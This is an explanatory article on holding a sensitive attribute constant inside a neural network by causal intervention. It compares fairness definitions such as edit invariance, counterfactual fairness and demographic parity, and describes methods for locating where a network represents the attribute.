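# Removing the causal effect of a sensitive attribute from a neural network by intervening on its internal representation

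## Neural networks as causal models, and what an intervention does

A sensitive attribute is a property of a person, such as race or gender, that a decision about that person should not depend on. A neural network, a program trained on examples, may infer such an attribute from its input even if nobody supplied it, and the attribute may then affect the output. Employers who screen job applications with a network can respond by deleting names or adding an instruction against bias. An engineer can also find the quantity inside the network that carries the attribute and overwrite it with the same value for every applicant, so that the application no longer affects it. *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models* (Zur, 2023), an honours thesis at Stanford University, describes this remedy using causal models, which are mathematical models for predicting what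 happens when someone changes one part of a system.

### Inferring an attribute from a name or a college

The first evidence that a name alone can change a decision came from studies of human employers. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers applications that differ only in a signal of identity. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names, using the name as a proxy for race. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this design to language models, using the name as a proxy for gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which researchers sent more than 83,000 applications and distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

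Two inputs form a counterfactual pair if they differ only in what they signal about the attribute, as "he feels happy" and "she feels happy" do for gender. Zur points out that "the doctor said that" and "the nurse said that" do not form such a pair, because they differ in more than a gender stereotype.

Keita and colleagues built pairs of this kind from 2,484 anonymised résumés, giving each a male and a female version with the same work history, education and skills. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the mean estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female mean. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", so the pairs differed in more than explicit gender markers.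 When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés otherwise identical wording, the male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

Deleting the name from a résumé does not hide the applicant's ethnicity or gender, because other lines can signal them too. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote résumés for jobs in Singapore that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a group. They asked language models to guess the applicant's ethnicity and gender, and graded the guesses by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 on gender. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, removing everything but the languages barely changed the ethnicity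 score. Removing the languages as well lowered it from 0.972 to 0.130.

A college on a résumé can signal race, as a name can. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, naming an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory University). The line biased the models' decisions about whom to interview. In this study the bias favoured Black applicants over White ones and, where the résumés signalled gender, women over men, so the direction of such a gap varies from one task to another. A college also signals prestige and region, and Karvonen and Marks concede that they cannot rule these out as causes. Their best evidence that race contributed is that the gap between the colleges shrank when they neutralised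 the models' internal pattern that corresponded to race in an unrelated set of texts. This suggests that a single internal quantity can represent race whichever cue on the résumé signals it.

### Structural causal models

The mathematics of structural causal models goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and an equation for each variable that has causes within the model. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, called its parents. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first changes the second while all other variables are held fixed, for at least one setting of those other variables. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each parent to the variable that depends on it. Variables without parents are the inputs, and their values come from outside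 the model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has an example about a gas grill, with three structural equations:

Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 0 or 1. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, then the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done (3).

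An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose someone sets the flame to low with kerosene and a match. The second equation becomes Flame = 1, and the meat comes out rare, at 1, while the gas level stays at 3. The intervention removes the arrows into Flame from the gas level and the igniter but keeps the arrow from Flame to the meat. Turning the knob still changes the gas level, but it no longer affects the meat.

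Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x₀) in *Causal inference in statistics*, to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x₀. In the grill example, a cook who knows that someone has pressed the igniter and sees a low flame can conclude that the gas level is low, but can conclude nothing about the gas after setting the flame by hand.

### A trained network as a causal model

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer consists of units, often called neurons, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. In a simple network, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has set the weights, they stay fixed, and the rule for computing each unit's activation is a structural equation in which the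 unit's parents are the units in the previous layer. The whole network is therefore a structural causal model whose variables are the input, the activations and the output.

A neural network is also an unusually convenient causal model, because its program contains every quantity on which its output depends. The equations for the grill leave out some conditions, such as the presence of oxygen, and a causal model of a labour market leaves out many more. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. To intervene, an engineer stops the program after a chosen layer, overwrites some of the activations with other numbers and lets the program continue.

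*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates an intervention with a small network. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂, and an output O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. A positive output counts as "true", and the network answers "true" only when both inputs are 1. On the input (0, 1), h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, so O = −1.2 and the answer is "false". Setting h₁ to 1.34 without changing the input leaves h₂ at 0.94, raises O to 0.48 and changes the answer to "true".

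Engineers need experiments to find which activations encode race or gender, even when they know all of the network's equations, because the equations contain only weights and sums. The site of an intervention is the set of activations, or the pattern across activations, that the engineer changes.

### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a site in a transformer has a more complicated address. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each of them. Every token position keeps a vector of its own through all the layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the account by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, each layer updates it in two steps. If x is the vector at one position when a layer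 begins, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

m = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = m + FeedForward(m)

and x′ is the vector with which the next layer begins. The attention step moves information between positions: it adds to the vector at one position material from the vectors at others. The feed-forward step works on each position separately.

Both steps add to the vector rather than replace it, so whatever one layer contributes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Attention also copies information between tokens, so a signal that starts at the tokens of an applicant's name can appear a few layers later at the last token of the résumé, where the model is about to produce its answer. An engineer therefore has to specify an intervention site in the residual stream by its layer, one or more token positions, and the part of the vector to overwrite.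 Intervening there can change what later layers compute but doesn't affect earlier layers.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

An intervention can overwrite not only a single activation but also the part of an activation vector that lies along a direction. A vector of n activations is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector u of length 1. The dot product h · u, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, measures how far an activation vector h extends along u. The orthogonal projection of h onto u is the vector (h · u)u, the part of h that lies along u. Subtracting it from h leaves a vector at right angles to u.

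If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection of h onto u is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Setting the amount along u to 0.5 and keeping the remainder gives (0.8, −0.6) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2). This changes both activations, even though the vector moves only along u.

A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a given set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two directions that are not on the same line give a plane. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the projection of h onto the subspace is the sum of its projections onto each direction. An attribute with more than two values, or one that the network encodes in several ways, may need a subspace of several dimensions.

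A direction can be a better site for an intervention than a single unit, as the small network above shows. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so the first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34) and the second along (−0.34, 0.94). Each hidden unit therefore depends on both inputs. Suppose an engineer runs the network on (0, 1) and wants it to continue as if the first input had been 1. Setting the amount along (0.94, 0.34) to 1 changes the hidden vector from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The output is then 0.08 and the answer is "true", as it is for the input (1, 1). Setting only the unit h₁ to 0.60 gives an output of −0.26 and the answer "false", because h₂ still has the value computed from the old first input.

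### A scorer of job applications

A very simple scorer is enough to show what an intervention does to a decision. The scorer computes two internal variables. One is S, a number that depends on the applicant's qualifications. The other is A, which is 1 if the name is typical of one group and 0 if it is typical of another. The score is

Y = S + A

and the name has no other way of reaching it. Emily and Lakisha send in the same résumé, and their qualifications give S = 3. The scorer computes A = 1 from Emily's name and A = 0 from Lakisha's, so Emily scores 4 and Lakisha 3. The two applications are a counterfactual pair, and the gap of 1 is the effect of the name.

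Now an engineer intervenes on A by replacing its equation with the same constant for every applicant. The table gives the scores for this pair and for a second pair with S = 5.

| Applicant | S | A from the name | Y before | Y with A held at 0 | Y with A held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Lakisha | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Emily | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Lakisha | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

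Within each pair, the gap disappears whichever constant A is set to. The intervention removes the arrow from the name to A, so the score cannot differ between the two applications. This is one of several senses in which a score may "not depend" on an attribute. The intervention also does more than deleting the name would. If the scorer also computed A from the college, an application without a name would still get a value of A from the word "Howard" or "Georgetown". Holding A constant blocks both cues, provided that neither affects the score by another route.

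The arrow from A to Y is still there, so the constant chosen for A affects every score. Setting A to 0 lowers both Emilys' scores by one point and leaves both Lakishas' scores unchanged. Setting A to 1 leaves the Emilys' scores unchanged and raises the Lakishas' by one point. Every score is one point higher with A at 1 than with A at 0, so the applicants rank in the same order either way. That order can differ from the one before the intervention. For example, an Emily with S = 3 used to tie with a Lakisha with S = 4, and now scores one point below her.

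## What it means for a predictor not to depend on an attribute

Holding the attribute A constant gave two applicants with the same qualifications the same score, but the qualifications themselves may also depend on A. If one group attends worse schools, its members will have lower measured qualifications before anyone scores them. "The score does not depend on A" can therefore mean several things, and a predictor can satisfy one meaning but not another.

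A small imaginary world is enough to tell five of these senses apart. Everyone in it has an ability U, a whole number from 1 to 10. All ten values are equally common in both groups, so U is independent of the attribute A. People with A = 1 attended worse schools, which costs them two points on the qualifications S that an employer can measure:

S = U − 2A

The employer sees S and A but not U. A predictor f turns each application into a score Ŷ, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7.

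### The attribute is not an input

In the simplest sense, a predictor does not depend on A if A is not one of its inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) lists this as "fairness through unawareness" and describes a case in which it fails. Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race without recording anyone's race. In the world above, a score equal to S does not use A, yet the employer interviews 40% of people with A = 0 and 20% of people with A = 1.

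Kusner and colleagues also tested unawareness on data from a survey of 21,790 law students. They trained a model to predict first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores, leaving out race and sex. Then they used a causal model fitted to the data to simulate what those college grades and exam scores would have been if the students' race had been different. The predictions shifted, though less than those of a model that used race and sex directly. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had almost no effect on grades or exam scores in the fitted causal model.

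### Edit invariance

A predictor f is edit-invariant if f(x) = f(x′) for every counterfactual pair of inputs x and x′. The edit that turns x into x′ does not change measured qualifications such as S, even if the attribute helped cause them. An engineer can check for edit invariance by running the predictor on both inputs, without knowing how the attribute affects other things in the world.

The result depends on which pairs of inputs are compared. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) defines a version for text, counterfactual token fairness, which compares inputs that differ by a swap of one identity word for another. Some of these swaps should change the output. Changing "black power" to "white power" makes a comment more likely to be toxic, so a toxicity classifier should not have to give both versions the same score.

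Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a related definition based on causes instead of edits. They write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if the attribute Z had been z, and call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. They think of an edited pair as a way of producing X(z) and X(z′), but an edit does not always do this. In one of their examples, Z is the sentiment of a product review, and an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" does not shorten the text, so the edited review may not be what a disappointed customer would have written. An edit produces the right pair only if the attribute affects nothing in the input except the words that the edit changes.

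### Counterfactual fairness

A predictor is counterfactually fair if the prediction for a person would have been the same had the person's attribute been different, with everything that the attribute causes changed too. Let X stand for a person's features other than A, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction that the person would have received with the attribute a′. Kusner and colleagues require that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

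for every score y, every alternative value a′ and every combination of x and a that occurs. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual features are x and a.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Consider an applicant with A = 1 and S = 5.

1. Abduction: infer the background variables, which nothing in the model causes, from what is known about the person. Here U = S + 2A = 7.
2. Action: replace the value of A with 0 and keep U at 7.
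3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A, which gives S = 7, and run the predictor on the new application.

A counterfactually fair predictor must give the same score to the real application (A = 1, S = 5) and the recomputed one (A = 0, S = 7), whereas an edit-invariant predictor must give the same score to the real application and a copy in which only A is changed (A = 0, S = 5). In most real cases the features do not determine U exactly, so the abduction step yields a probability distribution over U. This is why the definition of counterfactual fairness compares probabilities.

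Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. Veitch and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as counterfactual invariance applied to a protected attribute such as race or sex. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the two definitions are equivalent.

Counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with edit invariance. Zur equates counterfactual fairness with equal outputs on two inputs that differ only in gender. The distinction doesn't matter for "he feels happy" and "she feels happy", where gender determines only the pronoun, but it would matter for a résumé. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) likewise describes counterfactual fairness with a person's other attributes held constant. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part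 II)* (2025) avoids the confusion. In its example of a 27-year-old loan applicant, it points out that changing only the gender field ignores the connections between gender and the other fields.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) explain in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that the appropriate comparison depends on when the imagined change takes place. One question is whether a law school would have admitted a female applicant if she had been male when she applied. Her grades and test scores came earlier, so they should stay the same, and flipping the attribute is enough. If the question is instead whether the school would have admitted her had she been born male, her grades and scores may have to change as well.

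### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds if the predictions have the same distribution in both groups:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1)

for every y. Anyone with the predictions and the attribute can check this without a causal model. It constrains proportions, however, and not the treatment of any particular person. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits women and men at equal rates but picks only women who faced fewer barriers.

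Fawkes and Evans have a more extreme example. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let the output be 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1. Half of each group gets a 1, so parity holds, but everyone would have got the opposite result with the other value of A. Equal proportions are weak evidence of how many people are in this position. By Fawkes and Evans's formula, the share of people whose result depends on A could be anything from 0% to 100% if a predictor accepts half of each group, and as high as 20% if it accepts a tenth of each.

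### The attribute is not decodable

The last sense concerns the network's internal representation R of an input, meaning its activations at some layer. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as encoding group membership if R and A are statistically dependent, so that a classifier could recover A from R better than by guessing. The attribute is not decodable, in the strict sense, if R is independent of A. Whether this holds depends on the population as well as the network, since the same network can produce dependent representations when the mix of people changes.

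If every output passes through a representation that is independent of A, demographic parity follows. Suppose that Ŷ = h(R), where the later layers h receive nothing but R. Let B be any set of scores, such as all scores of at least 7, and let C be the set of representations that h turns into a score in B. Then

P(Ŷ in B | A = a) = P(R in C | A = a) = P(R in C)

The first equality holds because Ŷ is in B exactly when R is in C, and the second because R is independent of A. The last expression does not contain a, so the scores have the same distribution in every group.

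The proof fails if information about A reaches the output without passing through R. It also requires the units of R to be jointly independent of A, not just individually. Suppose R has two units. One holds the result U of a fair coin toss, and the other holds 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1. Neither unit alone contains information about A, but the two differ exactly when A = 1, so a later layer can recover A perfectly. A linear classifier cannot recover A from these two units, so preventing linear classifiers from recovering A does not guarantee parity.

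Parikh and colleagues came close to the guaranteed result in practice. They trained a network on the Adult dataset, a standard set of income records, to make its representation independent of the attribute. Their measure of decodability fell from 0.93 to 0.58, and the difference between the groups' positive prediction rates fell from 0.40 to 0.04.

### Fixing A in a predictor that corrects for it

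Suppose that the employer in the imaginary world has records of S, A and true ability for past employees, and fits a linear predictor by least squares. The result is

Ŷ = S + 2A = U

The predictor uses A to add back the two points lost because of worse schools. Kusner and colleagues prove this in general. If X = αA + βU and the outcome is γU, least squares gives X the weight γ/β and A the weight −αγ/β. With α = −2 and β = γ = 1, X has weight 1 and A has weight 2. The proof assumes that A has no effect on the outcome. If the records of ability were biased against one group, the predictor would learn that bias.

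Leaving A out of the training data gives a worse result. By the formula in the same paper, the best weight on S alone is then Var(U) / (Var(U) + 4 Var(A)). With groups of equal size, this weight is 8.25 / 9.25, or about 0.89, and the average score is about 1.8 points lower in the group with A = 1.

If an engineer finds where the trained predictor represents A and holds that value at a constant c, the score becomes S + 2c. The table shows the two comparisons for one applicant with ability 7 and A = 1.

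| Version of the application | A | S | S + 2A | A held at 0 | A held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Only the signal of A edited | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Had A been 0 from birth | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Before the intervention, the edit lowers the score from 7 to 5, so the predictor is not edit-invariant. It is counterfactually fair, though, because the submitted application and the one in the last row both score 7. After the intervention, the edit no longer changes the score, whichever constant the engineer chose. But the application in the last row now scores two points higher than the submitted one, so the predictor is no longer counterfactually fair. With A held at 0, this applicant misses an interview that the same person would have got as a member of the other group.

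The intervention achieves edit invariance but loses demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness. The original score, S + 2A, equals U, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the employer interviews 40% of each. After the intervention, the score is S + 2c, which is on average two points lower in the group with A = 1. With c = 0, the employer interviews 40% of people with A = 0 and 20% of people with A = 1. With c = 1, the rates are 60% and 40%.

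Averaging over the values of A does not avoid this. *CAFP* (2026) proposes averaging a model's predictions over both values of the attribute and proves that the result satisfies parity if the other features are independent of A and the groups are equally large. In the example, the average of S and S + 2 is S + 1, the same as holding A at one half, and the gap of 2 remains because S depends on A. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) proves that a weighted average of this kind is counterfactually fair if, once A is known, only the part of the input that A does not affect carries information about the outcome. The example does not meet this condition, because all the information about ability lies in S, which A affects.

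The result of holding A constant depends on facts outside the network. If both groups had attended equally good schools, S would equal U for everyone. The predictor S + 2A would then give people with A = 1 two undeserved points, and holding A constant would make it edit-invariant, counterfactually fair and equal across groups. The weights and the intervention are the same whether or not the schools were equally good, so an engineer cannot tell from the network alone which case applies.

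### Which senses imply which

Counterfactual fairness implies parity in the imaginary world if the score is a function of U, because U is independent of A. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for a well-known university admissions case, assuming that sex and the other variables have no hidden common cause.

The implication can fail when the data cover only a selected part of the population. Fawkes and colleagues make this argument about law schools, whose data include only people with good enough grades to apply. Suppose that in the imaginary world only people with S of at least 5 apply. Applicants with A = 0 have abilities from 5 to 10, averaging 7.5, while applicants with A = 1 have abilities from 7 to 10, averaging 8.5. The score S + 2A still equals each person's ability, so it remains counterfactually fair. But the employer now interviews 67% of the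 applicants with A = 0 and all of those with A = 1.

Anthis and Veitch found such gaps when they added a simulated attribute to the Adult dataset and built counterfactually fair predictors for three kinds of biased data. The difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions was almost zero (−0.0005) when the attribute distorted the recorded outcomes, 0.13 when the attribute and the outcome affected who entered the data, and 0.14 when selection depended on the attribute and the other features. In the second case, the predictor came close to satisfying equalized odds, which means equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same actual outcome. Their theorem about which group measure matches counterfactual fairness assumes that no two causal effects cancel exactly, so it does not cover predictors like S + 2A.

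The next table has one predictor for each way of satisfying some of the senses but not others. A row with "yes" under one sense and "no" under another shows that the first does not imply the second. The last column refers to the representation from which the predictor computes its output.

| Predictor | A not an input | Edit-invariant | Counterfactually fair | Parity | A not decodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
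| S, without A as an input | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| S, computed after receiving A and ignoring it | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 1 if the applicant attended a college that only one group attends | yes | no | no | no | no |
| S + 2A, from a layer that holds only this sum | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| S + 2A, from a layer that holds S and A separately | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| S + 2A, when only people with S of at least 5 apply | no | no | yes | no | no |
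| 1 if exactly one of A and a coin toss U is 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The third row assumes that the attribute affects which college a person attends and that the counterfactual pairs include applications with the college swapped. If the only signal of the attribute is a separate field and the edit changes only that field, a predictor that never receives the field is edit-invariant. If A is not decodable from a representation that every output passes through, the predictor satisfies parity. This is the only implication between any two of the senses that holds without assumptions about the world.

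### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal definition adds little to the statistical one. They observe that researchers who build counterfactually fair predictors treat the latent variables, such as ability, as independent of the protected attribute A. A counterfactually fair prediction for a person has the same distribution whichever value A takes. Because the latent variables are independent of A, averaging this equality over the people in a group shows that the predictions have the same distribution in every group, so counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

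For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They treat its output as the estimate of a latent variable u and define a new predictor that returns u. Since the original output was independent of A, so is u. Changing A in this causal model does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their result applies when they are given only the predictor and can choose the causal model themselves.

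*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, accepts that it implies demographic parity in the basic case, where the predictor depends only on latent variables independent of A. The implication does not carry over to models with other causal structures, or to versions of the definition that rule out only some of the paths by which an attribute affects an outcome. Kusner and colleagues had already proposed such a version for the Berkeley admissions data, where women applied to more competitive courses. A university might accept the effect of that choice and object only to a direct effect of sex on admission.

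Silva objects mainly to the converse, because calling a quantity a latent variable does not make it a trait people have independently of their group. For example, the coin-toss predictor's output satisfies parity, so Rosenblatt and Witter's construction treats that output as a latent trait and classifies the predictor as counterfactually fair, even though every person would have received the opposite result with the other value of A.

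Silva also shows that the problem remains when A is as good as randomly assigned. Each person has a score they would get in group 0 and another they would get in group 1, and both are normally distributed. A predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person's actual score is above their group's mean satisfies parity, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between the two scores. Someone one standard deviation above their group's mean would, on average, be ρ standard deviations above the other group's mean. The prediction is sure to stay the same after a change of group only if ρ = 1, and ρ cannot be estimated from any data because nobody belongs to both groups.

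The same doubt applies to S = U − 2A, which assumes that a person would have the same U in either group. Suppose instead that each person would develop an ability U₀ in group 0 and an unrelated ability U₁ in group 1, with both abilities spread evenly from 1 to 10. The data on S and A would look the same, and S + 2A would still satisfy parity. But an applicant who scores 7 in one group might have scored 3 in the other. Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, which a researcher has to state and defend.

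Rosenblatt and Witter compared three algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple ones designed to achieve parity, and two of the simple ones did better on fairness and accuracy. Silva replies that an algorithm built on a wrong causal model may well miss parity, and that this isn't evidence about the definition of counterfactual fairness.

Silva is right to reject the general claim, because the coin-toss example refutes it. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem establishes only that a predictor with parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model, and that model may be false. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless cites the equivalence as an established result. Rosenblatt and Witter do identify a practical weakness of counterfactual fairness, which is that a verdict is only as reliable as the causal model behind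 it. Álvarez (2026) makes the same point in *Implementing Causal Perception*, noting that two people using different causal models may disagree about whether the same decision satisfies the criterion.

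## Finding the part of the network that carries the attribute

Before an engineer can hold an attribute constant, they have to find where the network represents it. A classifier trained to predict an applicant's gender from a layer's activations can show that the activations contain this information, but even a perfect classifier doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. So the layer where the classifier is most accurate, though an obvious choice, may not be the right place to intervene.

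### Why decoding does not show use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple counterexample in which a language model is given one extra unit with no outgoing connections. The unit's activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A classifier can read the gender perfectly from this unit, but neither adding the unit nor overwriting it changes the model's output on any input.

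Similar cases occur in trained networks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a language model in which a linear classifier can recover the moral framing of a text, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

A classifier can also predict the attribute from something that merely correlates with it. In the imaginary world where S = U − 2A, a classifier that sees only the qualifications S can guess the group correctly 60% of the time, because only people with A = 1 have S of 0 or less. An engineer who overwrote S because of this result would delete the qualifications.

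### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests use directly. It runs the network on one input, the base b, while a site Z takes the value it has on another input, the source s. If N is the network and Z(s) the value of the site on the source, the result is

N with Z ← Z(s), run on b

Suppose the scorer is Y = S + A, the base is Lakisha (S = 3, A = 0), and the source is Emily (S = 5, A = 1). Replacing Lakisha's A with Emily's gives 3 + 1 = 4, the score for Lakisha's qualifications with Emily's name. Replacing Lakisha's S instead gives 5 + 0 = 5.

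In a trained network nobody knows in advance which site holds A. The researcher therefore writes down a small causal model H with a variable A, and proposes an alignment, which is a mapping from A to a site Z in the network. If the alignment is right, swapping Z in the network should have the same effect on the output as swapping A in the causal model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of a set D of base and source pairs for which this happens:

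IIA = (1/|D|) × the number of pairs (b, s) in D for which N with Z ← Z(s), run on b, gives the same output as H with A ← A(s), run on b

The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under an alignment if the two agree for every input and every intervention on the aligned variables. Researchers cannot try all of these, so they use the accuracy on a sample as an approximate test.

The test can distinguish between two alignments in the small network that answers "true" only when both inputs are 1. The causal model has a variable V for the first input and outputs "true" if V and the second input are both 1. Four possible bases and four possible sources give 16 interchange interventions. If V is aligned with the direction (0.94, 0.34), the network's output matches the causal model's in all 16. If V is aligned with the single unit h₁, which is wrong, the outputs still match in 15 of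 the 16 (94%), and differ only for the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1).

### Distributed alignment search

Testing every group of units is slow, and it fails when a variable is encoded along a direction that spans many units. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds that direction by training. A researcher can use it to look for gender in a language model.

1. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the sentence's subject, and the number k of dimensions that the attribute may occupy.
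2. Start with an arbitrary rotation R. This is a matrix that describes each activation vector by its amounts along a new set of perpendicular axes.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, giving the vectors h_b and h_s at the site. Rotate both, and replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹ and let the network continue from there.
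5. Compare the output with the counterfactual output, which the causal model gives for the same swap. Adjust R slightly to make that output more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

If the columns of P are the k directions whose coordinates the swap replaces, steps 3 and 4 together give

h′ = h_b + P Pᵀ(h_s − h_b)

so the base vector moves only within the chosen subspace. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) stresses, the network and the causal model both stay fixed, and training changes only the alignment. The researcher still has to choose k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how models choose pronouns, notes that the standard version requires a manual search over it.

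The choice of pairs matters as much as the training. If every source is the counterfactual partner of its base, the same résumé with another name, then copying the entire vector just before the output reproduces the source's output. The accuracy is 100%, but the attribute has not been located. A useful source also differs from its base in ways that should not carry over. If the base is a man with three years of experience and the source is a woman with ten, the correct result is the network's output for a woman with three. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a benchmark, RAVEL, whose pairs require other attributes to stay unchanged. Copying the whole vector is expected to fail on these pairs.

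Geiger and colleagues first tested the method on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. They asked whether the network computes the two equalities separately before comparing them. In the first layer, the best learned rotation reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of units. An alternative causal model, in which the network only stores the first object, scored about 50%, which is chance. The method can therefore rule out a hypothesis about how a network works even when the network solves its task perfectly.

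They also ran the search on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on this task. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could in networks with far more hidden units than inputs, because a larger space contains more accidental structure to exploit. A score from a large model should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained one.

### The difference between group means

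A cheaper method needs no training beyond that of the network itself. The researcher averages the activation vectors of each group and subtracts:

d = mean of h where A = 1 − mean of h where A = 0

The swap uses d, scaled to length 1, as its direction. d is calculated from the activations and the group labels without using the output, so later layers may not use this direction.

The direction d also includes every average difference between the groups, whatever the cause. Suppose a layer stores S and A in two separate units, and later layers compute S + 2A, the predictor that corrects for worse schools. In the imaginary world, people with A = 1 have an S two points lower on average, so d = (−2, 1). If we take an applicant with S = 5 and A = 1 and swap in the value along d from an applicant with S = 5 and A = 0, the vector moves from (5, 1) to (5.4, 0.8). The score stays at 5.4 + 2 × 0.8 =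 7, whereas swapping A alone would have lowered it to 5.

The swap has no effect because this predictor gives both groups the same average score. When the output is a weighted sum of the activations, applying the weights to d gives the difference between the groups' mean scores, which is zero here. Averaging over counterfactual pairs instead of whole groups solves the problem because the two members of each pair have the same S. Then d = (0, 1), and the swap gives 5.

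The simple direction often does well in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared methods on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and sentiment in six small language models. They measured the change in the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Summed over the sites, the change from a swap along the difference in means was 0.88 times the change from copying the entire activation vector. This figure excludes one task to which the comparison does not apply.

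### What the accuracy score hides

Interchange intervention accuracy counts how often the network's output matches the causal model's. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this measure uses only one quantity from the causal model, its output under the intervention. When that output is a yes or no, the measure loses two kinds of information.

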